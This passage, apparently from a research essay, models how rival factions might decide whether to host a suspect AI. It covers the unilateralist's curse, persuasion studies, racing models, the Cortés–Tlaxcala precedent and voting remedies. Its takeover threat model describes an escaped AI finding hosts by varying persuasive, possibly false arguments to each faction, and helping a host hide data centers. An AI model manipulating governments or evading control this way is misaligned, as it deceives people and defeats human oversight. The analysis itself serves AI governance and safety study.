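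The AI can also improve its chances by arguing its case. If it lowered every faction's risk estimate by 5 points, the chance that at least one of eleven accepts would rise from 65% to 85%. Its arguments can help even if they don't lower the average estimate. Suppose it makes a different case to each faction, and its arguments backfire as often as they work, shifting estimates up or down at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance still rises from 65% to 79%, because offending a faction that already refused only makes it refuse more firmly, while a faction that the AI wins over may let it in. An AI that needs only one host would therefore do well to vary its message, as Agent-4 does when it mentions personal gain to the leaders it thinks susceptible. An AI that needed many hosts at once would do better with a single false story that everyone believed.

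### How persuasive an AI can be

The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

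The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, ordinary members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 14. The debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

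The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Across the conditions, persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

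In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These participants were in a very different position from a cabinet deciding whether to host a suspect AI. They were paid volunteers talking to strangers, they had little at stake, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. A government would know, and would have advisers, intelligence reports and rivals arguing the other side. The study also measured agreement with a policy rather than estimates of a probability, so the 14 points cannot be used directly in the running example. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared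 with 7.0), which suggests that expertise helps a little. But a government might face weeks of conversation rather than 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The experiments suggest two easy precautions. The first is to wait. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In the fundraising experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But waiting doesn't help if the AI keeps talking to the government in the meantime, or if the government signs on the day it is most impressed. The second precaution is to limit the length and speed of the AI's messages. This would reduce its persuasiveness to that of a coached champion debater, which is still high. It would also protect only the government that imposed the limit,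 because the AI could still send longer messages to other governments.

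## When factions disagree about goals as well as risk

So far, the correct acceptance threshold has been 20% for all eleven factions, and they have departed from it only by misjudging their enemies. Real factions would have different thresholds because they have different things to win and lose. Allowing for these differences means dropping Bostrom and colleagues' premise that every agent wants what is best for all. A faction may then let in a dangerous AI without having made any mistake.

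### Accepting without an error

Suppose every faction values life under a treacherous AI at 0 and the help of a trustworthy one at 100. A secure faction values its present prospects at 80. It would gain 20 from a trustworthy AI and lose 80 to a treacherous one, so *B*/(*B* + *L*) gives the usual threshold of 20%. A faction losing a war might value its prospects at 40. It would gain 60 or lose 40, so its threshold is 60%. Desperation raises the threshold because the faction has more to gain and less to lose.

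If the true risk is 40%, accepting is worth 60 on average. The secure faction would fall from 80 to 60, but the losing faction would rise from 40 to 60, so it is right to accept even if it knows the risk exactly. Even if a trustworthy AI in the losing faction's hands did the other ten factions no harm, each of them would face a 40% chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 32. Their combined expected loss would be 320, compared with an expected gain of 20 for the losing faction.

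Better tests don't help here. The losing faction accepts this AI 91% of the time with the usual standard deviation of 15 points, and almost every time with a standard deviation of 5 points.

Desperation and optimism can also together lead a faction to accept the AI. A faction with a threshold of 35% would refuse if it knew the true risk, but it will accept if it underrates the risk by 5 points, whereas the secure faction has to underrate it by 20. The more desperate faction accepts 37% of the time, compared with 9% for the secure faction. If one of the eleven factions has this higher threshold, the chance that at least one accepts rises from 65% to 76%.

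Now suppose that the thresholds of all eleven factions vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of their risk estimates. The chance that at least one accepts is then 79%. On average, accepting factions estimate the risk at 20% and would tolerate 29%. Only about one in ten of them would still accept if it knew the true risk, so most acceptances still result from errors in estimating the risk. If the thresholds have a standard deviation of 20 points, however, more than half of the accepting factions would still accept if they knew the true risk.

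### How an observer could tell

The remedy depends on whether a faction takes a chance on the AI out of optimism about its safety or out of desperation. Better evidence can change an optimistic faction's mind, but a desperate faction needs better prospects. Asking the faction may not reveal its motive, since a government that knowingly gambled with everyone's future has a reason to claim that it thought the AI was safe.

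Which factions accept is more informative. Random errors alone would lead strong and weak factions to accept equally often, so acceptances mostly from the weakest factions would suggest desperation. But weak factions may also have worse tests, and noisier estimates would produce the same pattern.

A cleaner method is to change one thing at a time. If the faction expels the AI because of convincing new evidence of danger, while its enemies are as threatening as before, the faction had probably underrated the risk. If it expels the AI after receiving a security guarantee, without new evidence about the AI, the faction was probably desperate. Rotblat's case resembles the second, since he left Los Alamos once the German threat had gone. The method works only while the faction can still withdraw.

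Different goals also make refusals harder to interpret. A losing faction may, with some justification, dismiss its rivals' refusals because they lose less by refusing. In the earlier example, ten refusals raised a faction's estimate of the risk to 37% if the rivals used the ordinary threshold, but only to 24% if they used a very strict one. A faction willing to accept a risk of up to 30% would refuse in the first case and accept in the second. By the same reasoning, a refusal by a desperate faction is unusually strong evidence that an AI is dangerous.

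### The free driver

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies a case in which goals differ and nobody makes a mistake, that of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Doing it on purpose might cost around $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could pay alone.

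Cutting carbon emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to become free riders who leave the work to others. Cooling is so cheap that the danger is the opposite, a "free driver" who does too much of it. Weitzman supposes that nation *i* prefers a level of cooling *x*ᵢ and loses in proportion to how far the actual level is from that. He treats cooling as free and assumes that other nations cannot undo it. If each nation acts for itself, the actual level is

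*y* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The nation that wants the most cooling sets the level for everybody, so all the others get more than they want. Weitzman allows that the world might still be better off than with no cooling, and he proposes a voting rule to bring the level down.

Bostrom and colleagues use the same technology for one of their examples, and in both cases the nation with the highest number determines the outcome. In their example, the numbers are twenty nations' estimates of one true value, so the nations might come to agree if they shared their data honestly. In Weitzman's model, each nation already knows what it wants, so sharing data would not change the free driver's preference.

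A suspect AI could have a free driver too, because hosts choose how much power to give it as well as whether to let it in. If one government lets the AI run its weapons factories, the rest of the world faces the resulting danger, however carefully other hosts restrict their copies.

### An experiment without uncertainty

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested Weitzman's prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team played ten rounds with one other team, then fifteen rounds in a group of six teams.

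In each round a team received 150 units of play money and could buy up to 15 units of "production" at 4 apiece. In each group of six teams, two had an ideal of 2 for the group's total production, two had 6 and two had 10. Every team lost 10 units of play money for each unit by which the total differed from the team's ideal. All of this was public and the results involved no chance, so no team could misjudge the effect of its production.

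The best total for the group is 6. Each unit beyond that helps the two teams that want 10 and hurts the other four. But a team that wants 10 saves 10 by paying 4, so it keeps buying. In theory, the total reaches 10 and the teams together earn 87% of the maximum.

The average total was 9.8, and the groups earned 82% of the maximum. The teams that wanted the most accounted for 86% of production. They earned an average of 115 per round, compared with 70 for the teams that wanted the least.

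In half of the sessions, teams could also produce negative amounts, which cancelled other teams' production. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, yet the groups earned only 34% of the maximum. Theory had predicted 67%, with the rest lost because teams wasted money cancelling one another's production. Teams wasted less this way than predicted, and most of the loss came from wild swings in the total, which was zero or below in about 23% of cases and 15 or above in about 16%. Even the teams in the middle, which should have benefited, earned 67 rather than 109. The swings shrank as players gained experience but never disappeared. They were much smaller when only two teams played.

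The study was small, with six groups of six under each set of rules, and students playing for about 20 euros may not behave like governments. It still usefully complements the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, because its participants had different goals but all the same information, whereas theirs shared a goal but had different information. Groups did too much in both studies. The results under the second set of rules also give a reason for caution about attacking a host's data centers or planting a rival AI to balance the first, since such measures could bring the average outcome closer to the ideal and still leave everyone worse off.

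### More rivals and more information

Competition can also increase the danger by making each side less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

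If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*.
2. If it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. That costs *ε*/*n*.
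3. The team stops cutting when the two are equal, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

Adding teams increases the danger because each team is less likely to win and cause a disaster through its own carelessness, while the advantage from cutting safety stays the same. If the teams feel no enmity toward each other, they all choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

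| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information does harm because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Shulman similarly told Patel that a country a year or two ahead in AI could safely postpone building dangerous robot armies, but might take the risk once its rivals were close.

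Both patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and safety shortcuts matter a lot compared with capability, letting teams see one another's capabilities can be safer than letting each see only its own. Extra teams can also help when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take shortcuts and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

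In this model everyone knows exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, so the danger doesn't come from misjudging risk. Finding that more rivals came with more disasters would therefore not show that the unilateralist's curse was responsible. The two problems also call for different advice about sharing information. Factions that might underestimate an AI's danger should share what they know about it, but publishing how far ahead each faction is could make them all more reckless.

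### Fear of a less careful rival

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for a different mechanism. Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence, which would match or surpass humans at every mental task. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is, the country that deploys first wins a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer a loss *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The payoffs are

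deploying first: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − *π*) × *D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them, and the country deploys whenever *π* × *V* is greater than *I*. Suppose *π* is 60%, *V* is 10, *D* is 20 and *I* is 1. Deploying first is worth −3 and coming second is worth −8, so each country deploys even though it expects a loss. With the same *π*, *D* and *I*, a country deploys for any prize above 1.7, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 15. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region." Raising *D* to 50 moves the upper end of the range to 35 but doesn't change the lower end.

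The cancellation depends on each country being certain that the other will deploy if it doesn't. Let *q* be the probability of that. Deploying is then better than waiting by

*π* × *V* − *I* − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *π*) × *D*

and *D* drops out only when *q* is 1. In the example, a country should wait if it thinks its rival has less than a 37.5% chance of going ahead. The claim that a rival will accept anyway, which Shulman's imagined AI makes to its prospective hosts, is therefore powerful when the first to accept wins a private prize. It had no force in the original model, where the outcome was the same for everyone. Tan cites a RAND study in which restraint becomes stable once the feared loss exceeds the advantage of moving first. He explains the difference by timing, since the RAND players choose before the race has begun.

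Tan then lets each country believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first now beats coming second by

*π*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival))

He calls the last term the "saviour premium." If a country thinks its own AI has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 50% chance, the premium is 4 when *D* is 20. That exceeds the cost of 1, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan writes that this result formalizes the curse described by Bostrom and colleagues.

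But the two mechanisms respond differently to the same changes. In the curse, an agent acts because it wrongly thinks the action is good. Tan's country may think deploying is terrible and still prefer it to a rival's deployment. Accurate information removes the curse, but a country that really is more careful than its rival has the same reason to hurry even when it knows all the facts. Higher stakes also have opposite effects. In the eleven-faction example, raising the loss from four to nine times the gain lowers the threshold to 10%, and the chance that anyone accepts falls from 65% to 22%. In Tan's equation, raising *D* from 20 to 45 raises the premium from 4 to 9.

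The curse could still affect the comparison itself. Suppose two countries are equally careful, and each compares itself with the other using unbiased but noisy evidence. If their errors are independent, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one will conclude it is the safer. Tan's model takes such beliefs as given, but he cites real examples. In his reading, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have each publicly justified speed by claiming superior competence in safety, though at most one of them can be the most careful.

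An AI looking for a host could exploit this by telling each government that its rival would supervise the AI badly. To counter the fear of coming second, Tan suggests promising the loser a share of the prize. In the first example above, that share would have to be about 47% for the countries to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Rivals seem unlikely to agree to that, though a smaller share would still narrow the suicide region.

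### The Tlaxcalans and Cortés

The Spanish conquest of Mexico, Shulman's precedent for an AI that recruits human allies, allows a rough test of whether factions accept an alliance because of error or because of their circumstances. Several peoples could have joined Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs in 1519, and the Tlaxcalans were the most important of those that did. According to the archaeologists Fargher, Blanton and Heredia Espinoza, Tlaxcala had resisted absorption though the Aztec empire surrounded it entirely. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* also lists the Totonac and disaffected factions from Texcoco, one of the empire's leading cities. If random misjudgment had decided who joined, some of the allies should have been contented subjects of the empire. Instead, these allies were its enemies and malcontents, as the argument from desperation predicts.

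Rather than trust Cortés, the Tlaxcalans fought him at Tecoac and Tzompantepec, towns that Oxford University Press (2021) describes in a blog post about excavations nearby. One ruler, Maxixcatzin, advised peace, while Xicotencatl the Elder wanted to fight the strangers or at least test their strength, and his son led the attack. The Tlaxcalans learned from the fighting that Cortés would be a valuable ally, but they learned little about what he would do once the Aztecs had fallen, a weakness that also affects tests of a suspect AI.

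The Mexico News Daily article *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* suggests that the Tlaxcalans may have allied with the Spanish as the lesser evil. Under the treaty it describes, they had to accept the Spanish king and Catholicism, but they kept a separate identity and received privileges that other peoples did not. They lost the independence they had defended against the Aztecs, but if they expected to lose it anyway, they could reasonably have taken the deal.

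The historian Isabel Bueno goes further. In the El País interview *Isabel Bueno*, she calls Cortés a puppet in indigenous hands who had no choice but to trust his allies. Her view gets some support from the fact that Tlaxcala kept the alliance after the Spaniards fled the Aztec capital with heavy losses in June 1520. By then Tlaxcala's leaders had known Cortés for months and had seen him beaten, so their first impression of him cannot fully explain why they kept it.

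Tlaxcalan opinion was never unanimous, and the younger Xicotencatl's opposition led to his death. Cortés had him executed for desertion during the final campaign. According to the blog Executed Today, the anthropologist Ross Hassig suspects that the charge was a pretext, since others deserted without punishment. The blog also points out that the surviving accounts come from the conquistadors, who were hardly neutral, and that Xicotencatl left none. Hassig shows in *Xicotencatl* how much later opinion depended on the outcome. Colonial writers called the general a traitor and independent Mexico made him a hero, and both judgments reflected views of the conquest more than what he did.

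The Tlaxcalans' decision calls for the same caution, because the evidence suggests that they had good reasons rather than that they simply misjudged Cortés, although nobody recorded how likely they thought betrayal was. If they made a mistake, it was probably about Spain. They could hope to control a small, stranded force that depended on them for food and soldiers, but they had no way to judge the kingdom that would send more men after it. Peoples who had never met Cortés and had no say in Tlaxcala's decision also came under Spanish rule.

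## Deciding together

Tlaxcala's neighbors had to live with an alliance they had no part in making. Factions that face a suspect AI could avoid this by deciding as a group, so that the AI gets in only if the group accepts it. Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to do this. All serve what they call the *principle of conformity*, under which anyone who can act for everybody should do so less often, by just enough to cancel the curse.

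### Five remedies

The most thorough remedy is to share evidence. If the factions exchange test results and reasoning, each can replace its own noisy estimate with the group's. This is demanding because they have to know who the others are, find time to talk, and report honestly. Sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous. A laboratory can hardly explain why a new virus is worrying without revealing how to make it. A faction that has caught a suspect AI lying would face a similar difficulty, because explaining how would reveal its test methods to rivals and, if the explanation leaked, show the AI what to hide. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

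Deferring to an existing institution takes less discussion because the rules already exist. After two studies appeared in the early 2000s that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and seek outside advice. The procedure had no legal force, but it may have kept the least cautious editor from deciding for all the journals.

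National law can do the same for the companies within a country. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the countries still face the original problem, because the one with the most optimistic view of an action is the most likely to allow it. Suppose that 55 companies in eleven countries judge the AI in the running example, which has a true risk of 40%. If each company decides for itself, at least one accepts the AI 99.5% of the time. If each country leaves the decision to a regulator who judges no better than a company, at least one regulator accepts it 65% of the time, as before. If each regulator instead follows the majority of five domestic companies, this falls to 7%. National law therefore helps most where it combines several judgments.

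Where no suitable institution exists, a group can set one up. In mid-1974 many American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced from different sources, until they had discussed the dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Szilard's attempt in 1939 to keep uranium results secret had failed because one laboratory refused to take part. The microbiologists had an easier task, because their pause lasted less than a year and nobody who joined it risked losing a war.

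Another such procedure is a majority vote. Each agent forms its own opinion, votes, and abides by the result even if it still disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought." The result depends on the middle opinion, so one extreme estimate cannot decide it. The agents must be able to communicate, agree on who votes, and be willing to lose.

Agents who cannot communicate could imagine the vote instead and act only if they think a majority would be in favor. This adds little to shrinkage, because a faction that knows only that its rivals are testing the same AI has to predict their estimates from its own. The faction in an earlier example, whose estimate came to 16.5% after shrinkage, should therefore expect most rivals to find about the same risk and vote yes, so it accepts. Supposing that its ten rivals had refused, by contrast, raised its estimate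 to 37%. Bostrom and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they say the imagined vote helps only if the optimists realize that they are optimists. A faction could learn that it is an optimist from its rivals' public statements.

The last remedy is to let one arbitrary member decide. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of the tallest person, who acts on their own judgment while everyone else stands aside. Nobody has to communicate as long as everyone knows who is tallest. The group then decides exactly as well as one judge would. Bostrom and colleagues concede that nothing protects it from that judge's mistakes, and that a group is very unlikely to accept such a rule. Eleven rival states, for example, would probably not let the most populous of them decide.

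Bostrom and colleagues compare these remedies on a graph for five agents. The table gives figures calculated from their model for an action worth −1 and an action worth +1, followed by the average payoff over all actions when true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rule for five agents | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) goes ahead | Average payoff |
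|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | nearly 100% | 0.211 |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 84% | 0.282 |
| Strict common threshold | 8% | 95% | 0.332 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.352 |
| Average of all estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.364 |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the tallest-decides rule nearly matches the strict threshold. That is generous on these averages, because the rule achieves only about three fifths of the threshold's improvement over letting anyone act. The vote does better than their argument requires, achieving 92% of the improvement from full sharing although each agent reveals only a yes or a no. This matters for rivals, who may be willing to announce a verdict on an AI but would never share the intelligence behind it.

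### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among everyone able to take the action, mainly because that group is usually easy to identify, but they also give reasons to doubt this choice. Two of three capable agents might favor an action that millions of affected people oppose. The capable agents may also be a biased sample, because others who could have developed the means to act decided long ago that the action was a bad idea. With a suspect AI, the capable factions are those with enough computing power to host it, so a government that had kept its data centers small out of caution would have no vote.

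They also describe a case for excluding someone from a vote. Four of five nations agree to vote on a geoengineering project and abide by the result, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead regardless. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair because it gives up nothing, and excluding it might encourage others to commit to abiding by the result. But excluding it does not stop it from acting. In the running example, if ten of the eleven factions abide by a majority vote and one decides for itself, the AI gets in 9% of the time, almost always because of that one faction. If five decide for themselves, it gets in 38% of the time.

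### How many yeses

A group can also require more or fewer approvals than a majority. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), decades before Bostrom and colleagues wrote about the curse. They compared organizations whose members make honest mistakes about which projects are good. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead once any member approves it, while in a *hierarchy* every level must approve it.

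For two members who each approve a project with probability *p*, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the chance of approval as *p* × (2 − *p*) in a polyarchy, where either member can approve it, and *p*² in a hierarchy, where both must. Each faction in the running example accepts the dangerous AI 9% of the time, so two factions let it in 17% of the time as a polyarchy and 0.8% of the time as a hierarchy. If the AI's true risk were only 10%, each faction would accept it 75% of the time, and the two would let it in 94% of the time as a polyarchy and 56% as a hierarchy. A polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects than a hierarchy but rejects fewer good ones. Rival factions that can each host an AI form a polyarchy without anyone designing it.

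Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treated both as extremes of a committee that needs *k* approvals from *n* members. If each member approves independently with probability *p*, the committee approves with probability

*h* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. The table applies this to the eleven factions and adds two rules that don't count votes. The last column gives the average result per AI, as a multiple of *B*, if half of all AIs have a 40% risk and half a 10% risk. Accepting the former is worth −*B* and accepting the latter is worth 0.5*B*.

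| Rule for eleven factions | AI with 40% risk gets in | AI with 10% risk gets in | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 65% | nearly 100% | −0.08 |
| Three yeses | 7% | nearly 100% | 0.21 |
| Five yeses | 0.2% | 99% | 0.25 |
| Six yeses (a majority) | 0.02% | 96% | 0.24 |
| Nine yeses | nearly 0% | 45% | 0.11 |
| All eleven | nearly 0% | 4% | 0.01 |
| One chosen faction decides | 9% | 75% | 0.14 |
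| Average estimate below 20% | nearly 0% | 99% | 0.25 |

If one faction's approval is enough to accept an AI, the factions would do better to refuse every AI. Requiring three approvals instead removes most of the danger while rejecting almost no good AIs. Requiring unanimity is only slightly better than refusing every AI.

The best quorum follows from treating each vote as evidence. A yes is 8.2 times as likely if the AI is the safer kind (75% against 9%), and a no is 3.6 times as likely if it is the more dangerous kind (91% against 25%). After *k* yeses and 11 − *k* noes, the odds that the AI is the safer kind have therefore changed by a factor of

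8.2^*k* / 3.6^(11 − *k*)

The group should accept if this exceeds what Sah and Stiglitz call *β*, the share of bad projects times their loss, divided by the share of good projects times their gain. Here *β* is 2, because safer and dangerous AIs are equally common and the loss is twice the gain. Four yeses give a factor of 0.6 and five give 17, so the group should require five. Five remains the best quorum until dangerous AIs outnumber safer ones by more than about 8.5 to one. Beyond that, a majority is best. Letting one yes decide would be best only if safer AIs outnumbered dangerous ones by about 90,000 to one.

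Sah and Stiglitz also prove that a larger committee needs a larger quorum, though the quorum should grow by less than one for each new member. In this example, it should grow by about three for every eight factions that join. They write that scrutiny becomes slacker if the quorum stays the same while the committee grows. The unilateralist's curse is the case where the quorum stays at one.

These figures assume that the factions' errors are independent. None of these votes would correct a mistake that every faction shares. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgment.

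### When votes express interests

A voting rule has different effects when factions have different goals. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) examines what preferences an organization appears to have when its members want different things. Under unanimity, the organization behaves approximately like whichever member likes each option least, which makes it more cautious than its members. If one yes is enough, it behaves like whichever member likes the option most, which makes it bolder. If ten secure factions would tolerate a 20% risk and an eleventh, losing a war, would tolerate 60%, a world where one yes is enough will behave as if it tolerated 60%.

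Weitzman proposed a remedy for his free-driver problem, in which the nation that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. His rule lets nations vote on increases and requires a supermajority that depends on the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. Let too much cooling cost a nation *λ* for each unit above its ideal, and too little cost it 1 − *λ* for each unit below. If a share *s* of nations want more, a small increase is worth *s* × (1 − *λ*) to them and costs the others (1 − *s*) × *λ*. The increase does more good than harm when

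*s* > *λ*

so the quorum should be *λ*. If the two mistakes cost the same, a simple majority is right. Weitzman compares the matter to a criminal trial, where convicting the innocent seems much worse than acquitting the guilty and *λ* is therefore large.

The rule deliberately requires a supermajority for an increase but lets a minority force a decrease. With *λ* at 80%, nine of eleven factions would have to agree before a host gave an AI more power, while three could force the host to take power away. In Weitzman's model, the rule achieves the best outcome for the world as a whole without payments between nations. He acknowledges that this result rests on very strong assumptions, and he offers the rule as an idea worth discussing rather than a design ready for use.

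His rule and that of Sah and Stiglitz seem to disagree about the running example. The loss there is four times the gain, which suggests a *λ* of 80% and a quorum of nine, but the best quorum in the table is five. Each faction in the table already allows for the heavy loss by refusing any AI whose estimated risk exceeds 20%, so a quorum of nine would count the loss twice and shut out the safer AI more than half the time.

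Weitzman's reasoning fits a different case, in which everyone knows the risk but the factions differ in what they stand to gain. In an earlier example, a faction that was losing a war expected to gain 20 by accepting an AI with a 40% risk, while each of the ten others expected to lose 32. The corresponding *λ* is 32/52, or 62%, so seven of the eleven factions would have to agree, but only the one losing the war would. Real votes would reflect both judgments of the risk and interests, and nobody counting them could tell how much each contributed.

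### Votes from rivals

Rivals also have reason to lie. A government that plans to host the AI will play down its doubts, and one that fears the AI would strengthen an enemy will exaggerate them. If a faction warns its enemies off every AI, dangerous or not, they learn nothing from its warnings, even those that happen to be true. Kagel and Levin's bidders learned from the lowest estimate because the experimenters, who had no stake in the auction, announced it.

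Majority voting limits the damage from dishonest factions better than averaging their risk estimates does. If one faction reports a 100% risk for the safer AI to keep it from a rival, the average estimate falls below 20% only 66% of the time, down from 99%. If that faction instead casts a false no in a majority vote, the AI still passes 92% of the time. A few false yes votes for the dangerous AI do little harm. With three, it passes a majority vote 3% of the time, which is less often than a single honest faction would accept it. This rises to 13% with four false votes and 44% with five.

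Factions could also make lying harder. They could run a test together, with staff from each side watching, or share results that others can reproduce. They could seal their estimates and open them at the same time, so that nobody could adjust an estimate to offset someone else's. Someone they all trust could count the votes and announce only whether they had reached the quorum, to keep each faction's view private. None of these measures would reveal a faction that secretly ran a second set of tests and reported the more convenient result.

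### Making a refusal hold

A vote accomplishes little if the losers can ignore the result, and a faction that hosts the AI in secret has a strong incentive to ignore it. An agreement to refuse an AI therefore needs a way to detect when a member has accepted the AI, and a reason for members not to accept it.

Computing power is the most obvious thing to watch. Once an AI's weights leak, as Agent-4's do, whoever controls the supply of chips can limit the number of possible hosts. In the running example, going from eleven possible hosts to three cuts the chance that at least one faction hosts the AI from 65% to 25%, even if no one's judgment improves. But the remaining three would probably be the strongest factions, and those without chips would have more reason to feel desperate.

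Export controls show how far such power reaches. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese entities can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the best chips still open to them because China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Washington's stated aim is to keep its lead, and the controls don't stop an American company or an ally from accepting a suspect AI. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, which other countries can't count.

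Inspectors would have to establish that something is absent, which is harder than confirming that it is present. A huge data center is difficult to hide, but a modest one might be enough for an AI that only needs a foothold, and the AI could help its host conceal it. Inspections can still deter factions without being certain to succeed, provided the penalty is large. The factions that most underestimate the risk are the hardest to deter. A faction that estimates the risk at 13% expects to gain 0.35*B* by accepting, so if inspectors would catch it half the time, a penalty above 0.7*B* is enough to deter it. A faction that sees no risk expects to gain the full *B*, so at the same odds of being caught, deterring it takes a penalty above 2*B*.

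Compensation makes a faction less desperate but doesn't correct its errors in judging the AI. In the example of the losing war, the desperate faction valued its prospects at 40, while a secure faction valued its own at 80, and the desperate faction accepted the 40%-risk AI 91% of the time. If the ten secure factions gave it 4 points each, its prospects would rise to 80 and its chance of accepting would fall to 9%. Each donor would give up 4 points to avoid an expected loss of about 26.

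The payment also makes the donor more willing to accept the AI itself. A donor whose own prospects fall from 80 to 76 will tolerate a risk of 24% instead of 20%, and its chance of accepting this AI rises from 9% to 14%. A security guarantee avoids this problem if it reduces the donor's prospects by less than it improves the recipient's. Promising compensation also invites blackmail, since a faction that does not intend to accept the AI can claim to be tempted. In Veld's scenario, Washington combines inspections, sanctions and shared computing power, and more than a dozen countries still refuse. The inspectors there answer to one rival, and more countries might have been persuaded if they had answered to several.

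### What governments and companies have agreed

By late 2026, several arrangements already did a small part of this work. They differ in whether they combine judgments, whether they bind anyone, and which factions they include.

Joint testing comes closest to combining judgments. In late 2024 the American and British government institutes for AI safety jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. Governments that test an AI together can catch each other's mistakes and share what they find. But neither institute has authority over the other's government, and a shared method may lead both to miss the same problems.

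In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could see the internal systems that METR thinks they need to judge a model that behaves well in tests. Their reports would reduce noise in the judgments of every faction that read them, but those factions would then all rely on the same few people. The evaluators could do nothing about a copy of the AI that had left the company and approached a foreign government.

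On September 29 at the White House, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no foreign government or armed group is a party to it.

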